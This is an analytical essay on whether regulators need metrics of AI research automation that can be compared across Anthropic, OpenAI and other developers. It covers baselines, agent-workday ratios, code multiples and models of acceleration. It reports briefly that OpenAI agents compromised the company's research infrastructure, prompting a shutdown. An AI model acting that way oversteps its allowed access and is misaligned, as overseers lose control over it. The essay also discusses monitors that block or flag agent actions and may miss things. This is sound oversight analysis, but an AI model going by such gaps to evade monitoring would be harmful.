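# Does governing automated AI research require figures that can be compared across developers?

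## What is being measured, and what it means to compare it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. Firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, code and operate a computer. The firms now use these models to help build the next ones. Some publish figures on how far this has gone, but each firm counts in its own way. A government that wants to monitor or limit this automation has to decide how much those differences matter.

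### What AI research consists of

Developing a model is a cycle of experiments, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which largely means writing code and collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines that someone has to watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas.

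*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, also divides the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, fix the bugs and build the simulated environments in which models practise. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering. One participant from a leading AI company said he had generated around a thousand practice environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made alone.

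Automation of AI research ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing everything from idea to analysis. Definitions also differ. Toner and colleagues define automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research, which rules out automation without acceleration. Chan and colleagues define it as the use of AI to carry out parts of the work, whatever the result. Their definition is more useful for reading company figures because it leaves open whether automation accelerates anything.

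### Share of work, speed of work, pace of improvement

Reports on automated AI research tend to conflate three quantities: how much of the work AI does, how much faster the work goes, and how much faster the resulting models improve. Acceleration means how many times faster something advances than it did in a stated earlier period, so any figure for it must specify what is accelerating. Coding, research as a whole, and the capability of the models may accelerate by different amounts.

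Suppose a team has nine engineers and one lead, each working forty hours a week. Each improvement to their model takes 36 hours of engineering, plus four hours for the lead to check the result and decide whether to include it. The team therefore adds ten improvements a week. Then AI agents take over all the engineering and do it ten times as fast. Measured by the hours people used to spend, AI now does 90% of the work, and the engineering side could deliver a hundred improvements a week. But the lead can still check only ten, so the model improves no faster than before.

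The example is too rigid, since a real lead would skim the hundred and check the ten most promising, and the model would gain something from that. But the constraint has come up in practice. Human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude generated more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A flat pace of improvement is also less reassuring than it looks, because if AI takes over the lead's four hours as well, at the same tenfold speed, the pace rises tenfold while AI's share of the work rises only from 90% to 100%. Chan and colleagues warn of this case, in which AI does nearly all of the research, one human task holds everything back, and removing that last bottleneck barely shows in the metrics.

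Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, worked through the same shrinkage with real numbers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and nothing else has sped up, then under a standard economic model eight times the code means about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Research also needs computing power, which coding agents do not supply, and allowing for that reduces the overall speed-up to about 1.8 times. The estimate also depends on how wordy AI-written code is. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a shaky central estimate from an earlier METR trial, and speeds up unimportant code more than important code, output per researcher is about 2 times what it was before, rather than 2.8.

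Kwa presents the modelling as personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it, but it helps resolve an apparent contradiction between two figures. In April 2026 Anthropic had put its acceleration "well short of" a doubling, even though code output rose eightfold. The two are compatible because the acceleration figure measures the overall pace of AI progress, while the eightfold figure counts lines of code.

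Even "faster" has two meanings. In a survey of people who use AI tools at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what the respondent's team or leadership would find worthwhile). The two answers can differ when people use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Kwa lists examples from METR itself, including redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

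Models can also improve faster for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four measures of capability had sped up relative to a straight trend from 2023 onward, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. One of the three was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score so that models can be ranked over time. More computing power can also speed up improvement. Showing that models are improving faster because AI is doing the research therefore takes evidence from inside a firm.

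METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts this. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

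### Baselines, consistency and comparability

The meaning of "twice its previous pace" depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR's ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; a slower period would have given a larger multiple. The estimate also depends on the method of analysis and the choice of models. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

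A declared baseline is the earlier period and rate of progress that a developer names in advance and measures its later acceleration against. A developer that chooses the period afterwards can pick the one that gives the most convenient answer. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, as Chan and colleagues quote it, describes how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline".

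Own-trend monitoring judges a developer only by how its own figures change over time, so they must be measured the same way throughout. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy will still show whether its owner is gaining weight, provided nobody adjusts it. Cross-developer comparability requires that the same number from two developers describe the same state of affairs. Two people with faulty scales can each track their own weight, but comparing their readings may not show which of them is heavier.

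Claude led roughly 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026). OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Anthropic's figure classifies work by how much AI is in charge of it, while OpenAI's counts completed tasks of a certain length, so comparing them doesn't show which firm has automated more.

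A firm can measure inconsistently without meaning to. Anthropic divides its code output by the number of active contributors, which Kwa says means everyone who has written code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start coding, the average may drop even though no researcher has slowed down. Staff surveys drift because people get used to their tools and expect more before they count something as a real boost. Chan and colleagues add that once AI does a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. A Claude model assigns the ratings behind Anthropic's 26%, so a change of rating model could change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

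Comparability across developers also doesn't guarantee consistency over time. If every developer ran the same test on its models each spring, the scores would be comparable in any given year. But once the models solved nearly all of the test, every developer's scores would level off, no matter how fast the models kept improving.

### Why governments want figures at all

One worry is that oversight will weaken as AI does more of the research. The work then yields fewer outputs that a person can follow and leaves less time to review them, and Toner and colleagues expect human control over it to decline. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They also describe ways automation could narrow the gap. For example, AI agents leave extensive logs of what they do, and researchers who no longer write code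 could spend that time on checking. But researchers could equally spend the time making models more capable, which is one reason to want data on how they actually spend it.

The other worry is that faster progress leaves researchers, executives, lawmakers and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. It may also widen the gap between the systems inside a company and those that outsiders can examine. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Competition makes both problems worse, because even a developer that dislikes the effects of automation has to take into account that its rivals will automate as fast as they can.

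Public tests of released models help little with any of this. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only direct evidence from inside companies can. At the time of the workshop, governments relied almost entirely on what firms chose to release. Anthropic later voluntarily published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

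Some observers see automated AI research as the start of a feedback loop in which AI builds ever better AI. Others see a more ordinary advance in tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. Better figures may not settle this, because the participants started from different assumptions about how AI research works, and the same new data could leave both sides' views unchanged. They broadly agreed, though, that the extreme scenarios were possible and that governments should prepare for them.

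### Four uses and two positions

A government that had such figures could put them to four uses:

- It could attach a trigger to one firm's own trend. When a developer's research runs at, say, twice its declared baseline, some duty begins, such as an outside review.
- It could set a uniform threshold, one limit in the same terms for every developer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a voluntary relative of this idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Labs would adopt "common limits" that rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.
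- It could monitor a race, to see who is ahead, by how much, and whether the gap is closing.
- It could compute an industry aggregate, a single figure for all developers together. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, potentially in this form.

The case for comparable figures rests on the danger extending beyond any one company. A government cares more about how close any firm has come to doing research without people than about whether a firm is faster than it used to be, and it cannot learn this from metrics that each firm defines for itself. A developer that automated early has a high baseline, so it may show less change than a latecomer even while it is far ahead. Developers also have little reason to accept a limit if they cannot tell whether their rivals are under the same one. Chan and colleagues give the main technical reason, which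 is that firms may define tasks differently and credit AI's contributions differently, so without standard protocols anyone who compares or adds up their metrics could be misled.

Triggers that firms have written for themselves, such as OpenAI's 2024 baseline, imply a case for letting each firm keep its own metrics. On this view, the aim is to detect when a lab's research suddenly runs at several times its old speed, and a consistent series will show this in any units. Firms organise their research differently, so common categories would put unlike things under one label and give the government a ranking more precise than the underlying measurements. Standards also take time to agree, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025. A developer can declare a baseline and promise to keep its method fixed without waiting for its competitors to agree.

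## The figures developers publish now, and what their differences cost

Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to publish figures before there is a standard, and both explain, at least in outline, how they arrive at them. The figures depend heavily on what each firm counts, whose work it covers and who does the rating.

### How Anthropic gets its numbers

Anthropic's September 2026 figures are based on a list of tasks. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level. One Claude model investigated how staff carry out each type and how much AI is involved. A separate Claude model then rated each type on Epoch AI's six-point scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone).

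Claude "leads" work at AL4, where the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. One level lower, at AL3, AI "collaborates". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes this as agents doing large chunks of work under close direction while people make the decisions and combine the results. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work was at AL3 or higher in August, and none was at AL5.

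At least 64% of the work therefore sat at exactly AL3, one level below the threshold for the headline figure. If a different rater moved a quarter of that work up a level, the share Claude leads would rise from 26% to 42% without anyone working differently. The figure also depends on how tasks are listed. If every task type counts equally, a firm that splits the monitoring of training runs into ten types and leaves the choice of research direction as one will report more automation than a firm that does the opposite. Since Anthropic drew its list from July's records, the February figure presumably comes from rating the same list for an earlier month. That keeps the method constant but leaves out whatever people did in February and had stopped doing by July.

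Two monitoring systems supply the oversight figures. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The other examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. A low blocking rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things, so the figure is reassuring only alongside a test of the monitor. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations check such metrics, with access like that of its own risk assessment teams.

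*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, gives two different baselines for the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer. The opening compares the current level with 2021 to 2025, and a later passage compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Kwa took the baseline to be 2021 to 2024. Output per engineer was flat through 2024, so that baseline is about the same as 2024 alone, but output began climbing in 2025, so including that year raises the baseline. For example, if an engineer merged 100 lines a day through 2024 and 200 in 2025, and merges 1,600 now, the current level is 16 times the 2024 level, about 13 times the average for 2021 to 2025, and 8 times the 2025 level. The opening also describes what engineers ship "on average", while the later passage describes "the typical engineer". The average can be far above what is typical if a few people run large fleets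 of agents.

In an October securities filing, which Infobae covered in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September", Anthropic put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The multiple had risen more than fivefold in a single quarter. Some of the rise may well be real, since agents were working for longer and in greater numbers. But a change in which code counts, in who counts as an engineer, or from a median to a mean could also produce such a jump. The two multiples form a trend only if Anthropic counted the same things in both quarters, and nobody can establish that from the multiples alone.

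Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI increased output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower than that.

Two further series are useful for comparison with OpenAI. In the first, a Claude model counts a coding session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. For the second, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week.

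### How OpenAI gets its numbers

OpenAI's best-known figure is the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays in its research organisation. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) put it at 3.1 as of mid-August, up from below one before June. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so each eight-hour human day came with 24.8 hours of agent time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Those hours include the running time of subagents, which other agents start, and many of them run at the same time.

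Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns against reading 3.1 as research going three times as fast, because the figure measures how long agents run, not how many discoveries or successful experiments they produce. An agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds as much to the total as one that fixes it in the same time. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had reached 5.7 by November.

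On the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. On the agent side, it counts most usage but not all, because the tools change so quickly. If OpenAI starts counting a tool it previously missed, the ratio rises even if agent use has not.

Spending figures have a similar problem. OpenAI values its researchers' AI use at the prices its customers pay, so a price cut would lower the figures even if the agents did the same work. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By November, the top researchers were reaching $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

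OpenAI measures success rates by having an AI classifier look at what researchers asked for and determine whether the agent delivered it. The classifier also groups tasks by how long they would take a person. OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome it can't establish. The success rate rose in several groups between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

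November's figure of 46% unassisted success on tasks of two to four hours averages over very uneven performance. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). The average therefore depends a good deal on the mix of tasks. At those rates, a team that gives its agents four checks for every coding task would report 68% success, while a team that gives the same agents equal numbers of each would report 52%.

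The November figures come from a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It groups the metrics into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code changed, experiments, and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the report's charts show a rise of about 900% in researchers' use of coding tools since July and roughly eight times as many lines of code per contributor. The number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. In its September report, OpenAI had described the August number as a record high but cautioned that its computing power had also grown.

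OpenAI has also published data on computing power, but for a different purpose from Anthropic's. Anthropic reported how it divided its computing power between AI research and safety research during one week, 13 to 20 July. It added that safety work usually needs less computing power, so the share understates the effort. OpenAI traced how its security restrictions affected one kind of training. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted its Astra model further. Within a week, computing power for that class of model fell another 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. A sample from one of those weeks would not have represented OpenAI's year well, and one week in July may not represent Anthropic's either.

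### The other developers

Pistillo and colleagues say that frontier companies disclose this sort of information "voluntarily, sporadically, and each according to its own metrics". In their account of how far companies have handed research over to agents, every company-specific number comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may publish figures too, but anyone who relies on that account has none for them, and a government cannot assume that the missing figures are low.

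A developer loses little by not publishing its figures. It avoids the awkward questions that a flat line on a chart of experiments can raise, and it may keep useful information from its rivals. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting passages from METR's assessment, saying they could accelerate other developers. OpenAI argues that companies, itself included, should be required to track their progress publicly, and says it will continue to do so without such a requirement.

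### Which firm is further along?

An official trying to work out whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research would find four pairs of published figures that look comparable at first sight.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per human hour | 6 (August) | 3.1 (August), 5.7 (November) |
| Growth in code per person | 8 times (second quarter), over 45 times (third) | about 8 times (November, as Grendel1209 reads the chart) |
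| Tasks agents finish without help | 76% of the most open-ended (May) | 46% of those lasting two to four hours (November) |
| Agent activity that goes to review | 0.0001% or less | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Anthropic looks further along in every row, if less human review is a sign that AI is doing more of the work. But each row has problems.

Anthropic's six-to-one ratio covers employees across the company, while OpenAI's covers only its research organisation. If sales and legal staff run fewer agents than researchers do, Anthropic's ratio for research alone would be higher than six. Anthropic also counts only interactive agents, which lowers its figure further. Both differences strengthen the case that Anthropic is ahead. But Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the six hours include waiting, they contain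 little more than one hour of work, and the two ratios are comparable only if OpenAI's 3.1 includes waiting too. The date also matters, because an official who compared Anthropic's August ratio with OpenAI's November one would conclude that the firms were nearly level.

Anthropic has also said it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any time in August. If they ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 eight-hour agent workdays a day. To convert this to OpenAI's measure, the official would have to divide by the number of human workdays in Anthropic's research organisation, and would again need to know how many of the agents were waiting.

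The code multiples measure each firm's growth from its own starting point, and the starting points may differ. Anthropic's multiple is large partly because its 2024 baseline predates its coding agent, and Claude then wrote only a few percent of the company's code. The units differ too. Anthropic's June figure counts lines that engineers merged into the codebase, while OpenAI counts lines changed, which could include edits and deletions as well as new code.

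In their task success figures, Anthropic grades difficulty from trivial to open-ended, while OpenAI grades it by the hours a person would need. One scale can't be converted to the other, because an open-ended problem can take twenty minutes and a tightly specified one can take four hours. Each firm uses its own AI to judge success, and a more lenient judge could account for part of the gap between their success rates. The way each firm treats unclear sessions could also contribute. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. Dropping the unclear ones, as OpenAI does, gives a success rate of 50%. Keeping them in the total but not counting them as successes gives 40%.

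Pistillo and colleagues estimated the review rates from what each firm has disclosed. The rate for Anthropic counts the transcripts that people read, which is about 50 transcripts out of 50 to 100 million a week. That total is inferred from 100,000 flags a week, at one to two flags per thousand transcripts. The rate for OpenAI counts the share of its agents' coding work that its systems passed on for review, a step before human reading. If Anthropic's rate were also measured at that earlier step, using the work its monitors flag, it would be 0.1% to 0.2%, and the ranking would reverse.

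Anthropic's 26% comes closest to answering the official's question, but OpenAI has published no equivalent. The published figures support only a weak guess that Anthropic was using agents more heavily than OpenAI in August. Even if that guess is right, it doesn't show which firm is closer to doing research without people.

### What the differences cost

An official who ranks the firms despite these differences may put pressure on the wrong one. The differences also cause problems for anyone trying to follow the subject, and some of those problems have already appeared.

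A firm that defines its own milestones can also decide when it has reached them. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that by its own measurements it had succeeded, as Fortune (2026) reported. Its definition requires a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a reasonable definition of an intern, but one that ruled out human intervention would have been much harder to meet, given how often people stepped in on tasks of four to eight hours. Firms also have commercial uses for these numbers. OpenAI gave the 3.1 ratio as an example from its own team in an essay on what businesses can now afford to do with AI.

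Changes of definition are easy to miss because people who repeat a number rarely include its caveats. Anthropic's June report put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May. The Next Web used 80% in its headline, but The Decoder, covering the same report, used over 90%. Anthropic's figure for November was also more than 90%, so someone who read only The Decoder would think nothing had changed in five months. A share of code is a poor measure of productivity in any case. According to a guess in an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, the productivity gain for engineers would probably be less than twofold even at 90%, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

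Informed readers also compare figures that measure different things. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's November report should lower confidence in METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. Grendel1209 reasons that the two firms' models are not far apart, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a large effect should be visible at OpenAI too. This is sensible, and Grendel1209 allows that the firms may have different strategies. But METR estimated how fast models improve at well-defined tasks, while OpenAI reported experiments per researcher. OpenAI's figure can stay flat while models improve faster, if agents help researchers pick better experiments or if computing power limits how many they can run.

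Pistillo and colleagues, who want a minimum reporting standard because the metrics are inconsistent, read too much into one figure. Their opening summary takes the rise from under 1% to 26% to mean that firms are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But AL4 describes work that AI does under human supervision, and later in the same report they write that such consequential decisions remain under human control. If specialists can misread the figure, a busy legislator probably will too.

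None of this shows that either firm meant to mislead. Both publish their caveats, and the harm so far has mostly been confusion. The more serious risk is that a firm under pressure could exploit the same loose reporting to mislead people without lying, by dropping a series of figures that had become embarrassing and promoting another.

### The case for letting metrics vary

Nobody yet knows which metric is the right one. Chan and colleagues argue that none of them tracks the extent of automation or its effects perfectly, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. In OpenAI's November data, the use of agents rose steeply, the amount of code rose with it, and experiments per researcher barely moved, so any one of those series alone would have been misleading.

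Setting a common standard too early is also risky. OpenAI says that easily gathered indicators, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret, and that indicators closer to actual progress are hard to build and validate. A standard written in early 2026 might well have used lines of code, because every firm can count them. Regulators would then have watched a multiple rise from 8 to 45 in a quarter, with little idea of what it meant for research.

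This is a good argument for each firm publishing many metrics, but a weaker one for each firm publishing different metrics. If OpenAI also reported the share of work its agents lead, and Anthropic also reported experiments per researcher, outsiders would have more variety and could also compare the firms. The argument does support a period in which firms try out metrics, some of which fail. Even then, a firm could state its baseline, population and rater beside each figure, and recalculate the old figures whenever one of these changes. This would remove much of the confusion without obliging anyone to adopt a rival's metric.

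Anthropic and OpenAI have already started to borrow from the same source, Epoch AI, but they measure different things. Anthropic uses Epoch's automation levels to rate how much of each task AI does. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with Epoch's taxonomy of research tasks, which has six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It then counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that the agents produce in each category, and finds that high-level planning accounts for very few of them. But planning doesn't take many words. An agent might choose a team's next experiment in a sentence or two, then write thousands of lines of code to carry it out. Agents could therefore be doing a fair amount of the planning even if it accounts for a small share of tokens. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to rate the tasks themselves, as Anthropic does.

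## Which calculations need common units: trends, rankings and industry totals

Anthropic and OpenAI count different things, which ruins some calculations and leaves others intact. A simple model shows which. Let *a* be a firm's true acceleration, meaning how many times faster its research runs than it did in the declared baseline period. Let *r* be the acceleration the firm reports. Suppose the two differ by a factor *k*, which depends on the firm's tools, its definitions and the optimism of its staff:

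*r* = *k* × *a*

An earlier METR trial with open-source developers shows how large *k* can get. As Kwa recounts it, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. They would have reported a speedup factor of 1.2 when the true factor was 0.8, so *k* was 1.5.

The factor also varies between groups of people. In METR's survey of AI users, its own staff gave lower estimates of the change in the value of their work than any other subgroup. METR suspects that they had its findings about inflated self-reports in mind. A developer whose researchers had read those findings might therefore report a smaller figure than a rival that had sped up just as much.

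### A firm's own trend

Suppose a firm has a *k* of 1.5 and its true acceleration rises from 1.2 in spring to 1.8 in autumn. It reports 1.8 and then 2.7. Both figures are too high, but the second is 1.5 times the first, which matches the true growth. *k* multiplies both figures, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. A rival with a *k* of 0.8 and the same true acceleration would report 0.96 and 1.44, which is also a rise of 1.5 times. An official can therefore follow either firm's trend without knowing *k*, as long as *k* hasn't changed.

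Kwa reasons this way about the wordiness of AI-written code. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in the first of these quarters, and the later models didn't seem much wordier than the earlier ones. Wordiness therefore inflates all three figures by a similar factor and explains little of the rise from 2.5 to 8. It matters more for the comparison with the baseline years, when people wrote the code. Kwa cautions that the factor may grow with automation, because researchers who no longer have time to read the code won't notice it getting longer.

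If *k* does change, the trend can mislead in either direction. For example, a firm might have a true acceleration of 1.5 and a *k* of 1, under a rule that requires an outside review at 2. If its true acceleration stays the same but a new logging tool picks up agent work the old one missed, raising *k* to 1.4, the firm will report 2.1 and trigger an unnecessary review. If instead its true acceleration rises to 2.1 in the same quarter that it stops counting experimental code, lowering *k* to 0.7, it will report 1.47 and avoid a review it should have had. A firm can prevent both errors by running the old and new methods side by side for a month and dividing out the ratio between their results.

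A series of estimates can shift both because the method changed and because what it measures changed. Mowshowitz reports that one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models. That increase may come partly from new progress and partly from counting models that the earlier estimate left out.

Even a shared index contains firm-specific factors. METR worked from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and its figure of 1.9 drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR gives two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case *k* has since risen and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which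 case *k* differs between firms and Anthropic's own trend is sound as long as its tuning practices haven't changed.

### When a metric exaggerates

A fixed factor is the easy case. Many metrics respond more than proportionally, so that each further bit of acceleration moves the figure by more than the last. A simple way to represent this is to raise the true acceleration to a power *g*:

*r* = *a*^*g*

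In an invented example, firm A's figure rises fourfold and firm B's rises twofold, so A seems to have accelerated twice as much as B. But A counts lines of code, for which *g* is 3, while B counts something that tracks research directly, with a *g* of 1. A's true acceleration is therefore the cube root of 4, or about 1.6, while B's is 2. The figures rank the two firms in the wrong order, and they would do so even if each firm kept its own series consistent.

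Exponents of this size are realistic. Kwa converts eight times the code into 2.8 times the output per researcher, which implies a *g* of 2, and into about 1.8 times the overall pace of research, which implies a *g* of roughly 3.6. The exponent depends on how a firm works. If its researchers used to spend only 30% of their time coding, instead of the 50% Kwa assumed, eight times the code would mean about 1.9 times the output per researcher. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and is substantially unsure of it.

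An exponent distorts a firm's own trend less. The reported figure still rises when the acceleration rises, but by the wrong amount. A trigger set at a doubling of the reported figure would go off at a true acceleration of only 1.26 if *g* is 3, and not until 4 if *g* is one half. Whoever sets the trigger needs at least a rough idea of the exponent, or has to accept that the metric may double when the pace of research has not.

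A ranking can be correct even when the exponent is unknown, provided every firm has the same one. If both A and B reported figures with a *g* of 3, the firm with the higher figure would have accelerated more, though the gap between them would look far too wide.

### Equal multiples of unequal baselines

Even a perfect measurement of acceleration doesn't show which firm is progressing faster. Suppose firm A gained 10 points on a capability index in its baseline year and firm B gained 20. If both then double their pace, they correctly report the same acceleration, but A now gains 20 points a year and B gains 40. The difference between their annual gains has grown from 10 points to 20. A would have to quadruple its baseline pace to match B's current pace, and an official looking only at the multiples would then think A was progressing faster.

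Comparing speeds therefore requires a common unit, such as points on one index or hours spent on one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used hours on one task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

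If other developers gave their staff the same task and used the same older model as the reference, a result of 1.8 would mean much the same thing at each of them. But it would show only how much a model helps a person with one task that has a clear measure of success, not how fast the whole firm's research runs. Chan and colleagues also warn that the results of such trials are hard to compare over time because participants vary in skill, and differences in skill between firms' engineers would make results hard to compare across firms too.

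### Acceleration of what

Two firms can also report accurate figures for different stages of the same process. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic, shows how much such figures can differ. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and works backwards to the researchers.

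A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, the pace of algorithmic progress must more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if algorithms used to contribute two units of progress a year and increases in computing power contributed one, doubling the total means reaching six units a year. Computing power still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute five, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

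Cotra then estimates how much labour faster algorithmic progress requires. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and combine in a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula that Kwa also used. Under this model, progress grows with the square root of labour, so algorithms that improve two to three times as fast require four to nine times the labour.

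The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the labour speed-up may need to be about tenfold, meaning that researchers think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. She calls the figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

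At any given moment, a firm could truthfully report that its models are improving twice as fast, that its algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, or that its researchers are working ten times as fast. An official who received the tenfold figure from one developer and the twofold figure from another would think the first was far ahead, when it might not be ahead at all.

The official could convert one into the other only roughly, because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and assumes that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms. On those numbers, a fourfold labour speed-up makes AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3. Redwood Research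 also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change the 5.3 to about 3.7 and 21 respectively. It reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about 8. Anthropic said in the spring that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If that uplift was the fourfold gain its staff reported, the required speed-up would be about 40, which Redwood Research finds hard to believe.

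These figures leave out Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which is one reason her estimate is higher than 5.3. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Redwood Research's model is by Ryan Greenblatt, whom Cotra thanks for help with the modelling.

The conversion also magnifies any error in the starting estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2. With Redwood Research's numbers, an acceleration of 1.3 corresponds to a labour speed-up of about 2, and an acceleration of 3 to about 12.

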